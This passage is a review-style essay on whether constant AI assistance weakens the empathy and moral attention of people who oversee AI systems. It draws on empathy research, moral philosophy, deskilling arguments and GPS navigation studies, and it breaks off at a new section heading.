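# Does constant AI assistance dull the empathy and moral attention of human overseers?

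## What are empathy and moral attention, and why might overseers of AI need them?

A human overseer of artificial intelligence (AI) is anyone who rates, reviews, approves or monitors an AI system's work, or who can correct or stop it. Many overseers now use AI themselves to summarise cases, recommend decisions and draft replies. This help might make them less sensitive to the people affected, and so worse at judging how an AI behaves. Whether it does depends first on what that sensitivity consists of.

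A benefits office might answer claimants through a chatbot and employ a reviewer to check the replies. A woman writes to ask when her payment will start again. It stopped after she missed an appointment because her son was in hospital. Halfway through a long paragraph, she adds that the electricity meter has run out and that her son's medicine has to stay in the fridge. The chatbot's draft thanks her for getting in touch, correctly explains why the payment stopped, links to the appeal form and gives the correct waiting time of four to six weeks. It doesn't mention the office's same-day hardship fund. The reviewer ticks her boxes for accuracy, tone and policy and sends the reply.

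Several things could have gone wrong in the reviewer, and the everyday word "empathy" covers most of them. She may have taken the message for a routine complaint and not understood that the writer was frightened. That would be a failure of cognitive empathy, the understanding of another person's feelings. Or she may have understood the fear but felt nothing, which would be a failure of affective empathy, the sharing of another person's feelings. Compassion is concern for another person's welfare together with a wish to help, and a person can have it without sharing the feeling (Klimecki, 2015). A calm nurse in an emergency ward, for example, may have a great deal of it. The reviewer might even have shared the claimant's fear so strongly that she wanted the message off her screen, a reaction psychologists call empathic distress.

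Moral attention is noticing that a situation affects someone's interests or rights, before judging what to do about it. The reviewer could have understood the claimant's fear, felt some of it, wished the claimant well and added a kind sentence to the reply, yet still missed that a dead meter would cut power to the fridge and spoil the medicine. A colleague who felt no warmth toward the claimant might have noticed the problem on reading the word "fridge".

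Experimental evidence supports treating these capacities as distinct. *On the interaction of social affect and cognition* (Preckel, Kanske and Singer, 2017) describes a task called EmpaToM, in which volunteers watch videos of about fifteen seconds where people tell neutral or distressing stories. After each video, the volunteers rate how they feel and how much compassion they have for the speaker, then answer a question about either what the speaker is thinking or plain facts. Volunteers who strongly shared the speakers' feelings were not reliably better at working out what the speakers were thinking. Sharing distress could even make this harder. Activity in a brain region involved in sharing distress reduced activity in a region important for perspective-taking, and this reduction was associated with worse answers.

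Their review also uses evidence from clinical groups, treating psychopathy as understanding others' feelings without sharing them and autism as roughly the reverse. The autism claim is weaker, because critics in The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* doubt that the usual tests measure adults' grasp of other minds at all. *Neuroscience and compassion* also quotes reviewers who found "a large divergence" between brain studies of compassion. The behavioural finding that people good at one of these abilities are often ordinary at another is better supported.

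### How researchers measure them

Most measures of empathy and compassion rely on self-report. Vieten, Rubanovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of empathy and compassion*, counted 503 instruments, of which 412 were self-report scales, 53 used reports from others such as patients or colleagues, and 38 used trained observers or behavioural tasks. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard scale, has 28 items in four parts, which cover taking another's point of view, imagining oneself into fictional characters, concern for others, and personal distress. Raimondi (2023) traces the scale to the psychologist Mark Davis's view that a good scale should assess cognitive and emotional empathy separately.

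Anyone can see what such items measure, and few people like to admit that they are cold. Of the 559 validation papers that Vieten and colleagues gathered, only 38 checked the scores against people's tendency to give flattering answers.

People are also poor judges of their own cognitive empathy. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-rated cognitive empathy accounts for about 1% of the variance in task performance, a correlation of roughly 0.1. A newer, much smaller comparison, *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, found no significant relation for cognitive empathy (a correlation of −0.06) but a moderate one for affective empathy (0.31).

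*Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* suggests that questionnaires may measure how inclined people are to take another's perspective, while tasks measure how well they can. The difference matters for overseers because a study that tested only ability would miss a lack of inclination. The benefits reviewer, for example, may be perfectly able to work out what a message means to its writer but not be in the habit of doing so at four in the afternoon.

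Tasks that measure empathy also have problems. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants look at 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes and choose the word that fits each expression. Young (2025) reports in *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust* that researchers have used the test in more than 1,500 studies, and that Wendy Higgins and colleagues have raised new doubts about its reliability and validity. Murphy and Hall, who defend the test, respond that the critics have mistaken poor reporting for poor validity. The critics reject this charge in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024). The dispute may not matter much here, since the benefits reviewer sees only text.

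The Empathic Accuracy Task is closer to real encounters. Participants watch videos of people telling emotional stories and continuously judge what the speaker is feeling. *Measuring Empathy in Schizophrenia* (van Donkersgoed, Sportel and colleagues, 2018) used the task with patients and healthy volunteers. Perspective-taking questions like those in EmpaToM test whether someone can infer a belief or intention. Both kinds of task measure understanding, so someone could score well on either without caring about the other person.

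Other researchers measure behaviour instead of feelings. They give participants money to share or withhold, or ask them to write to a prisoner who has committed a violent crime. Helping is the outcome a claimant would care about, but it reveals little about why someone helped. A reviewer who forwards the message to the hardship fund may have acted out of compassion, to follow a rule, or for fear of an audit. Vieten and colleagues add that nobody knows how closely behaviour in these laboratory tasks matches behaviour in real settings.

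Tests of moral sensitivity come closest to measuring moral attention, but they are the least developed for this purpose. *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing*, a systematic review, includes the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire, which asks nurses how far they agree with nine statements about their sense of moral burden, moral strength and moral responsibility. This method is weak because people cannot report an issue they failed to notice. A better test for overseers would hide an urgent need in an ordinary-looking case, give no hint of it, and count how many overseers raise it.

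### Noticing before judging

Noticing is part of the most widely used model of ethical decision-making, which the American psychologist James Rest developed by working backwards from observed behaviour to the processes that must have produced it. *Chinese insurance agents in "bad barrels"* lists four processes: ethical sensitivity (recognising that an ethical issue is present), ethical judgment, ethical intention and ethical action. Sensitivity comes first because nobody can solve a moral problem without knowing that there is one. The benefits reviewer may have excellent judgment, and would say no at once if asked whether the office should let a child's medicine spoil over a missed appointment, but the question never came up.

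Some writers in this tradition distinguish sensitivity, the ability to notice, from awareness, the act of noticing on a given occasion. The distinction is worth keeping because an overseer's awareness could fail in a hundred cases due to how a screen presents them, even if her sensitivity is intact.

Rest treats noticing as a step towards a decision, but two twentieth-century philosophers thought it was most of what a moral decision requires. One was Simone Weil, a French philosopher and political activist who made attention the centre of her ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simone Weil* explains attention as a "negative effort" rather than hard concentration. One suspends one's own thought, keeps what one knows within reach but out of the way, and waits for the other person's situation to become clear. Weil thought that people who search for an answer are too eager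 to find one and so accept a false one. Attention can reveal what a sufferer is going through, the particular protest that someone harmed is making, and the social conditions behind the suffering. Good feelings do not supply this attention. *Simone Weil on paying attention to others* reproduces a passage which states that "Warmth of heart, impulsiveness, pity are not enough" and in which love of one's neighbour comes down to being able to ask, "What are you going through?"

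The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch took the idea of attention from Weil and described it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". In her best-known example, a mother-in-law, M, thinks her son's wife, D, is vulgar and juvenile but always behaves well towards her. M comes to suspect that she herself is jealous and a snob, so she looks again, and in time she sees D as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch supposes that D has moved away or died, so M's conduct towards her cannot change, and still holds that M has done something moral.

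The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Iris Murdoch* distinguishes three points at which this kind of attention can fail. A person may not notice that anything calls for it, as when she doesn't register that someone nearby is in distress. She may notice but be too self-absorbed to focus. Or she may focus but still see the other person through resentment or fantasy. The benefits reviewer failed at the first point, about which Murdoch writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see."

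Murdoch asks for more than moral attention in the plain sense of noticing whose interests are at stake. Julius King, a character in one of her novels, perceives other people's weaknesses precisely and uses them to do harm. So good oversight takes more than noticing. Good will isn't enough either, because a well-meaning overseer who doesn't notice whose interests are at stake will approve the reply.

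Murdoch also held that what people attend to shapes what they later notice and neglect, as Panizza explains in *Attention in Iris Murdoch (1919–1999)*. If that is right, an overseer who seldom needs to look closely because AI is always assisting might lose some of the ability to do so, a worry that ethicists call moral deskilling. Murdoch's claim is a philosophical thesis about character, not an empirical finding.

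### Who the overseers are

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) note in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* that the EU's AI Act already requires overseers to have the skills, training and authority to do the job. They find that research has concentrated on technical competence and organisational procedure, and has investigated moral deliberation and responsibility far less. Overseers' jobs differ widely, above all in how much an overseer sees of the person affected.

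Raters compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and developers train the model on those marks. Raters often see only a few typed lines from a user, yet if they prefer smooth replies to attentive ones, the model can learn to treat everyone that way. Testers try to make a system misbehave before its public release. They have no actual user to consider, so they have to imagine who would be hurt and how, which takes cognitive empathy more than feeling.

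Content moderators decide what happens to posts and images, many of them flagged by software. They see so much suffering that sharing too much of it is probably as real a danger for them as sharing too little. Operators approve the actions that an AI agent proposes, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The person affected may appear only as an account number, so above all, operators need to notice that there is a person. Professionals who sign off AI advice, such as doctors, caseworkers and loan officers, often meet the patient or client and can ask questions. The benefits reviewer is somewhere in between, able to read a person's own words on the screen but not to hear her voice.

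### Does good oversight need empathy?

Some people would not want overseers to be more empathic. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to what one should do, because people feel most for those who are near, appealing or like themselves, and very little for those they know only as statistics. He would have people rely on compassion and reasoning instead. A later paper that Bloom co-wrote also argues that human empathisers tire and do badly with marginalised groups, according to Landes and Everett's summary in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*.

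The objection is persuasive in the benefits office. Suppose a second claimant, a man, has the same dead meter and needs the same medicine, but writes only three flat lines about it. A reviewer who goes by her feelings may help the woman who wrote well but approve the chatbot's reply to the man without looking closely. Her feelings also won't alert her to a chatbot fault that costs ten thousand claimants a few pounds each. The EmpaToM findings give Bloom some support, since sharing feelings strongly did not make people better at understanding others and sometimes made them worse.

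Defenders of empathy reply that it reveals harms that rules miss. Whoever wrote the reviewer's checklist had not thought of refrigerated medicine, and no checklist will cover every such case. Crafa and Scantamburlo, drawing on the historian Lorraine Daston, treat discretion as part of applying any rule, because someone has to recognise the exception. *Simone Weil* (Thomas, 2020) recounts that Weil went further and called the appeal to rights "ludicrously inadequate" as an answer to extreme suffering. The philosopher John McDowell, whom Murdoch influenced, compared kindness to a perceptual capacity, by which a kind person sees that a situation requires something they could not have derived from general principles.

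The two sides are largely discussing different uses of feeling. Bloom opposes using it to rank people's claims, and the case against that use is strong. The defenders value it for finding claims that nobody has listed. The main question is whether people can find those claims just as well without feeling anything. Some clearly can, like the cold colleague who stopped at "fridge". Others may reread the message because they feel a twinge of unease, and experiments whose task directs people to a speaker's feelings do not test whether unease has this effect.

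Moral attention matters on either view, because even Bloom's reasoner, who sets feeling aside and weighs all the harms impartially, can weigh only the harms she has noticed. Attention also need not share empathy's faults, since Weil meant it to be impersonal, owed to a stranger as much as to a friend.

In practice, moral attention has biases of its own. Blum (2022), in *Notes to Iris Murdoch*, gives the example of meritocracy, the belief that people's position in society is entirely their own doing, which can keep those who hold it from seeing the "unsuccessful" clearly. A reviewer who thinks that way about claimants may read a hospital visit as an excuse. Bloom's complaint about partiality therefore applies to moral attention too, but while Bloom recommends trusting empathy less, the remedy for biased attention is to look at more people more carefully.

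### Four kinds of effect

Suppose the office now gives the reviewer an AI summary of each message, and the summary leaves out the fridge. She misses a need that she would have caught in the full text. This is a during-use effect, a change that is present while she uses the aid, and it may vanish as soon as she goes back to the original messages. If she returns to them that afternoon and still skims, that is an after-effect, a change that researchers can measure soon after they take the aid away. A lasting change is a change in ability or disposition that persists for months or years. Transfer occurs when an effect carries over from one task or setting to another, as when a reviewer who learned to skim benefits messages also skims when she starts checking a medical chatbot.

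These claims need different evidence. Comparing people with and without an aid shows only what happens during use. To find an after-effect, researchers have to remove the aid and test again. To find a lasting change, they have to follow people for months and have a fair comparison group, since people who choose to rely on software may have differed from the start.

Vieten and colleagues cite a review of 103 compassion-training programmes in health care that criticised the field for not checking whether gains lasted or carried over into clinical practice. Landes and Everett think it plausible that people who leave too much empathy to AI will get worse at it, as with other skills, but they do not claim to know the long-term effects.

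Transfer is the hardest of the four to establish, and most of this subject depends on it. There is far more research on drivers, doctors and users of social media than on people who oversee AI. A result about drivers applies to overseers only if finding one's way through a town and reading a claimant's message use some of the same habits or abilities, which has to be argued for separately.

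## How could help from a machine weaken or strengthen attention to people?

Whether an effect transfers to overseers, and how long it lasts, depends on how it comes about. If an aid does harm by making people hurry, the harm should stop when they slow down, while damage from leaving a skill unused should build slowly and outlast the aid.

### The moral deskilling argument

The best-known argument that technology can slowly damage moral skill comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, a paper about drones, armed robots and automated cyber-defence. Sociologists already used "deskilling" to describe how machinists lost skills when factories bought automatic tools, and Vallor asked whether soldiers could lose moral skills in a similar way. She argues that moral skill comes from practice, that practice needs occasions, and that some technology removes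 those occasions. If all three premises hold, people who work with that technology will lose moral skill or never acquire it.

Vallor follows Aristotle in treating moral skill as necessary for virtue but not sufficient. An honest person wants to tell the truth and has also learned whom to tell, when and how. Someone who wants to be honest but lacks the skill will keep getting it wrong. Vallor later extended the argument to new media and social robots, and then to everyone. Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, a review of her book *The AI Mirror*, quotes her as saying "We acquire virtues by doing".

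People plausibly learn moral skill through practice, but it is less clear whether they lose it when they stop practising. Motor skills do fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and found that, without use, people lost half of their gains from training after about six and a half months for accuracy and about thirteen months for speed. Skill at mental tasks tends to fade faster than skill at physical ones, so skill at reading a claimant's message may also fade quickly if that is a similar kind of task. But a reviewer who stops reading messages closely at work still has neighbours, friends and perhaps children to attend to, so her moral skill never goes unused in the way a motor skill can. Nobody appears to have measured how fast moral sensitivity decays.

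Some philosophers doubt that moral knowledge can fade with disuse. Doyle (2020), in *Remembering what is right*, discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People can forget their Latin, but it would be ridiculous to say that one had learned the difference between right and wrong and then forgotten it. Ryle argued that knowing the difference includes caring about it, and people don't stop caring by forgetting. Doyle defends a weaker version, in which someone who remembers a moral fact without caring about it lacks moral knowledge in the full sense. McGrath (2019), in *Moral Knowledge*, disagrees, arguing that people can forget moral knowledge much as they forget other things.

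Vallor's worry applies even if Ryle was right. The reviewer still knows that a child's medicine matters, but she might lose the habit of stopping at the word "fridge", and that seems more like forgetting Latin than forgetting the difference between right and wrong. Ryle's view also suggests that she could get worse by ceasing to care. A test that only counted missed needs couldn't show whether she had lost the habit or stopped caring.

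#### Where the practice comes from

Vallor thinks people need real moral practice, not just ethics textbooks, and she doubts that simulators carry enough moral weight. She argues that supervisors are fit to override a decision only if they have made many decisions of that kind and had their mistakes corrected. If machines make all of those decisions, the next supervisors will have nowhere to learn. The ethicist Charles Ess (2025) calls this failure to acquire a skill "no-skilling", as opposed to losing one. Vallor also thinks that approving a machine's decisions isn't a good substitute for making them, since an operator who supervises dozens of drones and has a fraction of a second to veto a strike cannot study what is happening on the ground.

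Sigurd Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that this treats military virtue as a special kind that people can learn only in war. Most soldiers see too little of war to form their character there, so they must develop it beforehand. His example, whom Vallor herself admires, is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in a family that denounced racism, and had been a boy scout and active in his church. If ordinary life taught Thompson what he needed, it might also prepare the supervisor of an autonomous weapon.

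One hero's childhood is weak evidence, since many of the soldiers who did the killing had presumably been to church too. Hovd is probably still right about the general ability to see that someone is in trouble, but his argument is weaker for job-specific knowledge. An experienced reviewer may know that people who ask when a payment will restart have often already run out of something, and no upbringing teaches that. If moral deskilling happens, it should appear first where noticing depends on this kind of expertise.

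Hovd thinks the more likely danger lies in institutions. What people can do depends on their surroundings, just as what basketball players can do depends on their league's rules. He sees little ethical problem if knowledge moves from professionals to procedures and software, provided the institution as a whole keeps it. On this view, the office could manage with a less perceptive reviewer if its software reliably caught every medical need. But if her job is to catch what the software misses, her loss of perceptiveness matters.

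Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, also considers the influence of people's surroundings but reaches a more worrying conclusion. Novices learn from mentors both how to use a skill and why it is worth having. In an office where nobody reads closely any more, a new reviewer may never learn that close reading is worth the effort, and willpower won't make up for that.

#### What happens to the freed hours

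Vallor concedes that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it. Computers took over filing and copying from many office workers, who moved on to more demanding work. Ferdman also accepts that losing some skills can free time to learn others, but she doesn't think this excuses the loss of basic human capacities such as care.

The same AI software can give a reviewer more or less moral practice, depending on how her manager uses the time it saves. Suppose she handles 40 messages a day at ten minutes each, and AI summaries cut this to three minutes each, saving her 280 minutes a day. If her manager lets her use that time to telephone claimants whose cases look odd, she will get more moral practice than before. If the manager raises her quota to 133 messages, she will get less practice per case and perhaps less overall.

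*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) also raises the possibility that people always hand over the same narrow task first, so that one skill declines while the others don't. For the reviewer, that task would be the first reading of a message, which is when noticing happens. The paper suggests that attention to one's own character might turn the loss of technical skill into a gain in humanistic skill, but it offers no sure method. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), a later chapter by Vallor, warns that present economic and political conditions may prevent automation from eventually creating richer work, as it did in the past. The time saved can therefore provide new occasions to attend to people in place of those lost, but only if somebody arranges it.

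### How much of this has anyone tested?

There is very little evidence on this question. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI specifically, and these relied heavily on self-reports. The work on moral deskilling was mostly conceptual, with a few systematic reviews and a quasi-experimental classroom study that found a modest effect.

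Žnidarič and colleagues designed their review to find harms, deliberately left out benefits, and did not grade the quality of the studies. The number of studies they collected therefore does not show whether digital technology does more harm than good. On moral deskilling, they found mainly arguments that harm is possible, even though they were looking for harm.

### Quicker ways to lose sight of people

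Other explanations predict that attention will suffer while people use an aid, even if no skill decays. Most also predict that it will recover soon after they stop.

Help from a machine could weaken attention to people by drawing it to the screen. In Karl's study *From Imagination to Simulation*, 22 master's students worked on ideas for tackling homelessness in Barcelona, with or without a chatbot. Eye-tracking showed that the chatbot's window drew the assisted students' gaze. They later scored lower than the others on the fantasy part of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (2.39 against 3.00), while perspective-taking did not change significantly. This is weak evidence, because the fantasy questions concern fictional characters, not homeless people, and Karl acknowledges that the study can't show that looking at the chatbot caused the difference.

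Evidence about smartphones also counts against a simple version of the idea. Žnidarič and colleagues note that the supposed "brain drain" from merely having a phone nearby is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. If screens do harm, people probably have to be looking at them. The reviewer reads the claimant's words on a screen too, so the AI's panel competes with those words for attention. Eye-tracking could confirm this explanation if reviewers who looked at the panel longer missed more needs in the message, and hiding the panel restored their performance. The explanation would fail if their eyes moved to the panel but they noticed just as much.

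A machine can also change how people appear to an overseer. Vallor discusses an algorithm from the US military academy at West Point that ranks members of a terrorist network by their value as targets, and asks whether officers who acted on its rankings would exercise any moral skill. Ferdman draws on research in which people readily recognise someone as a moral agent through voice and gaze when they meet in person, but must make more effort when they don't. An overseer who sees only a risk score lacks the person's words as well as their voice and gaze.

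Summaries can leave out important details or dull reviewers' attention to the details they include, and these two harms are easy to confuse. A reviewer who misses the fridge because the summary left it out may still be paying attention. To show that the format itself dulls attention, researchers would have to keep the fridge in the summary and find that reviewers still overlooked it more often than in the original message. If reviewers overlooked it only when the summary left it out, the remedy would be better summaries.

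#### Effort and hurry

People may also avoid empathy because it is hard work. Cameron, Hutcherson, Ferguson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, tested this with an "empathy selection task". On each trial, participants chose between two decks of pictures of people. With one deck, they had to try to feel what the person was feeling. With the other, they had to describe the person's outward features, such as age and sex. Neither choice required them to give money or help anyone. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck only about 35% of the time. They tended to avoid it even when the people pictured were happy, so a dislike of sharing pain can't be the whole explanation.

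An AI summary gives the reviewer something like the describing deck for every case. If people avoid empathy because it takes effort, she is likely to open the original message less often when a summary is available, and least often when she is tired. This differs slightly from empathy offloading, in which people make less effort because they believe the AI can supply the empathy. In the same experiments, participants who were led to believe they were good at empathy stopped avoiding it, so an aid that made reviewers more confident in reading people might bring them back to the original messages. If reviewers opened just as many messages with a summary as without one, effort would not explain much.

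In the classic experiment on hurry, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students one at a time to another building to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning, who was working for the experimenters. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. About half of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan. They helped more often than the others, 53% against 29%, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample.

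Some of the late students in Darley and Batson's study seemed not to realize that the scene called for a moral decision. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had noticed the man but felt torn because the experimenter was relying on them. Darley and Batson did not conclude that either group was callous, and only the first had failed in moral attention. A reviewer with 90 messages still in her queue might act like the second group, who kept walking, if she sees the word "fridge" and moves on.

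An AI could give overseers time to pause over a case, or make them hurry if managers raise quotas. Researchers could test how much hurry matters by fixing the minutes per case and comparing reviewers with and without the AI. If the difference in their attention to people disappeared, time pressure had caused it. If it remained, it had another cause, perhaps that reviewers using the AI felt less that the decision was theirs.

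### Ways a machine might sharpen attention

The reviewer in the benefits office missed the dead meter while ticking boxes for accuracy, tone and policy. Software could tick those boxes for her. If the routine work was using up her attention, she should then spend longer on the claimant's own words and notice more unflagged needs. If she instead used the spare time to handle more cases and noticed no more needs than before, the software would only have made her faster.

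Software could also bring overlooked people to her notice. Despite her worries, Vallor suggests that AI could show soldiers morally important features of a battlefield instead of deciding for them. In the office, it could flag every message that mentions medicine, including the one from the man who wrote only three flat lines. That would help with the partiality Bloom criticizes, since a flag doesn't depend on how movingly someone writes. But reviewers might stop looking for anything the software hadn't flagged. A fair test would therefore include needs that the software misses. If reviewers caught more of the flagged needs and fewer of the others, the software would have shifted their attention without increasing it.

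Finally, overseers might learn from an AI that responds well. Vallor's own account gives some support to this, because she holds that people first acquire a virtue with guidance from someone who already has it. She doubts that autonomous weapons could provide such guidance, since they react too quickly and "think" too differently from people. But she allows that AI could give soldiers useful feedback on their habits. A written reply is easier to learn from than a split-second decision to fire. The reviewer could notice that a draft dealt with the electricity before the appeal form, and ask herself why.

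But she might learn only to sound warm, and still overlook the fridge. To find out, researchers would have to take the AI away and give her new messages with different hidden needs. She would have learned to pay attention if she noticed more of those needs than reviewers who had never used the AI, but not if only her phrasing had improved.

Several of these processes could operate at once, and most of them could explain a missed need. The table lists comparisons that could distinguish them.

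| Route | What it predicts | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Moral skill fades without practice | Noticing declines over months and stays poor at first when the aid is gone | Follow assisted and unassisted overseers for a year, then score their first unaided cases before they relearn |
| The screen competes with the person | More time on the AI's panel, more missed needs | Track gaze, then hide the panel |
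| People appear as scores or summaries | Overseers miss needs even when the summary includes them | Present identical facts as a summary and in the person's own words |
| Empathy takes effort | Overseers open fewer original messages, especially when tired | Make the original optional and record who opens it |
| Hurry | The harm disappears when there is enough time | Vary time per case and use of the aid separately |
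| Routine work removed | Overseers read for longer and catch more unflagged needs | Automate the checklist and hold the caseload steady |
| Overlooked people flagged | Overseers catch more flagged needs and no fewer unflagged ones | Include needs that the software misses |
| Good responses modelled | Overseers notice more in new cases after the aid is gone | Remove the aid and score noticing separately from tone |

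## What has GPS navigation done to skill and to contact with strangers?

Researchers can test some of these predictions on GPS (Global Positioning System) navigation, an aid that people have used for years. People once found their own way every day, and researchers can easily take the device away and see how they manage. GPS also removes a reason to talk to strangers, because a driver with a phone doesn't need to ask for directions. A driver could lose either the skill or the contact without losing the other.

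### Learning a place

Someone who follows a GPS device through a town may learn less about that town, but this doesn't make them worse at navigating the next one. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who reads only the summary of a message knows less about that claimant but may read the next message as well as ever.

In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, ten people drove a route with a GPS display and eleven drove it with brief spoken directions from the experimenter. Everyone then drove it again without the display. The GPS group took the right action at 71% of intersections, compared with 84% for the group that had been given spoken directions. This is an after-effect of using GPS, but the study measured it only on memory for one route.

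Attention to the screen may be part of the reason. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at a GPS-like map learned less about a virtual environment and took longer paths without the map. But people who are already lost probably look at a map more, so looking at it may not have caused their poorer results.

Maps can also help. In *Do mobile maps help or hinder?*, Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026) had 45 people walk through an unfamiliar neighbourhood three times in a week, with and without a mobile map. With the map, they were better at retracing the route and pointing towards places, but seemed slower to learn landmarks on the first walk. They recalled turns and estimated distances about as well either way. The map showed the whole route and the walker's position, and walkers could zoom and rotate it, according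 to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge* (Ying, Hilton and colleagues, 2025). Without the map, they followed an experimenter. They didn't have to choose the route in either case, so the experiment can't show how following a map compares with finding one's own way.

People can retain what they learn while navigating with a map. Kapaj, Hilton and Fabrikant (2024), in *Long-Term Landmark and Route Memory Retention*, retested 25 people about two years after a single walk with a map that displayed landmarks. The participants recognised fewer buildings than in the first test but recalled the turns just as well. Everyone had used a map, so the study cannot show whether unaided walkers would have remembered more.

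### Does the skill itself fade?

The study most often cited as evidence of a lasting loss of skill is by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes without GPS.

People can find their way through such a maze by using spatial memory to build a mental map of where landmarks lie in relation to one another. This depends on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They can also use a stimulus-response strategy, learning what to do at a given point, such as turning left at the church. This strategy depends on the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, and works well on a familiar commute but badly when someone approaches the church from the other side. Following turn-by-turn directions resembles the stimulus-response strategy, so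 Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy GPS users to rely on it more.

One of their mazes had twelve paths leading from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw neighbouring paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair hid an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Participants who had learned that an object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but those who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids would often go wrong. In a second maze, participants also drew a map and described the landmarks they had noticed.

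Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). The largest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation between drivers. Dahmani and Bohbot reported 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance in this first session, nine of them statistically significant.

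A single session can't show whether anyone had declined. The researchers hadn't planned a follow-up, but about three years later they invited all 50 drivers back, and only 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime got worse at drawing the map (−0.52) and at the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relation could be very strong or almost absent. There was no such relation for the first trial with the new pairs (0.05).

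Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS probably caused the decline. They reason that if people had turned to GPS because their navigation was failing, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, and they didn't. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but did worse once the pairs changed, and their ratings weren't significantly related to performance in the second maze. Someone's navigation could therefore have worsened for another reason and led them to use GPS more, without lowering their self-rating. In the follow-up, the confidence interval for the relation between GPS hours and changes in self-rating ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which is too wide to rule out much. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

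Larger studies disagree about whether relying on GPS is related to poorer navigation. Topete and colleagues ran two studies with 249 participants in all. In the smaller, in-person one, people who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a new virtual environment. They may have lost a skill by not using it, or they may always have been poor navigators who sensibly used GPS. Both could be true, each making the other worse. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested 822 people with a mobile game whose scores predict real-world wayfinding, and found no significant relation between scores and reliance on GPS. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that, among healthy older drivers, heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but did not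 navigate measurably worse.

Differences in how people use GPS may explain some of this disagreement. Participants in the studies by Topete and colleagues used it most often to estimate journey times and check traffic, and used it less in places they knew. An hour of checking traffic on a familiar road probably replaces less of a driver's own navigation than an hour of following turn-by-turn instructions, but a questionnaire about hours of use counts them equally.

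Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled results from 18. People who used GPS more tended to have poorer knowledge of their environment (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their sense of direction lower (−0.25). GPS use was not significantly related to wayfinding, or how well people reach a destination (0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.41).

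The wayfinding result doesn't show that people keep the skill. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review measured how people did while they were using GPS, so they tested the person and the device together. In the ninth, by Fajnerová and colleagues, people wore glasses with built-in GPS navigation for around three hours a week. After three months, their wayfinding did not differ significantly from that of people without the glasses. This comes closer to testing whether people keep the skill, but three hours a week is light use, and Miola and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias.

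Miola and colleagues rated five of the 23 studies at high risk of bias and another 11 at moderate risk, so about 69% had a moderate or high risk. None of the experiments reported keeping participants or researchers unaware of who was in which group, and only seven of the 11 experiments reported assigning people at random. Miola and colleagues caution that their checklist came from health care and doesn't fit this kind of research perfectly.

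War has also disrupted GPS for a whole population. *Human navigation under GPS jamming* surveyed people in Israel, including a representative sample of 402, about widespread jamming between 2023 and 2025. Many were distressed. Respondents memorised routes, used offline maps and drove less to new places, but kept relying on GPS. The survey shows that people felt dependent on GPS, but it doesn't show that they had lost skill, because losing a convenience can be distressing in itself.

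GPS can therefore leave people knowing less about the places they pass through, but the evidence that it makes them worse at navigating for years is weak. A better study would assign some drivers to use GPS more and others to use it less for a year, then test everyone without it. Studies of colonoscopy have at least compared doctors' unaided work before and after an AI aid was introduced.

### Asking strangers the way

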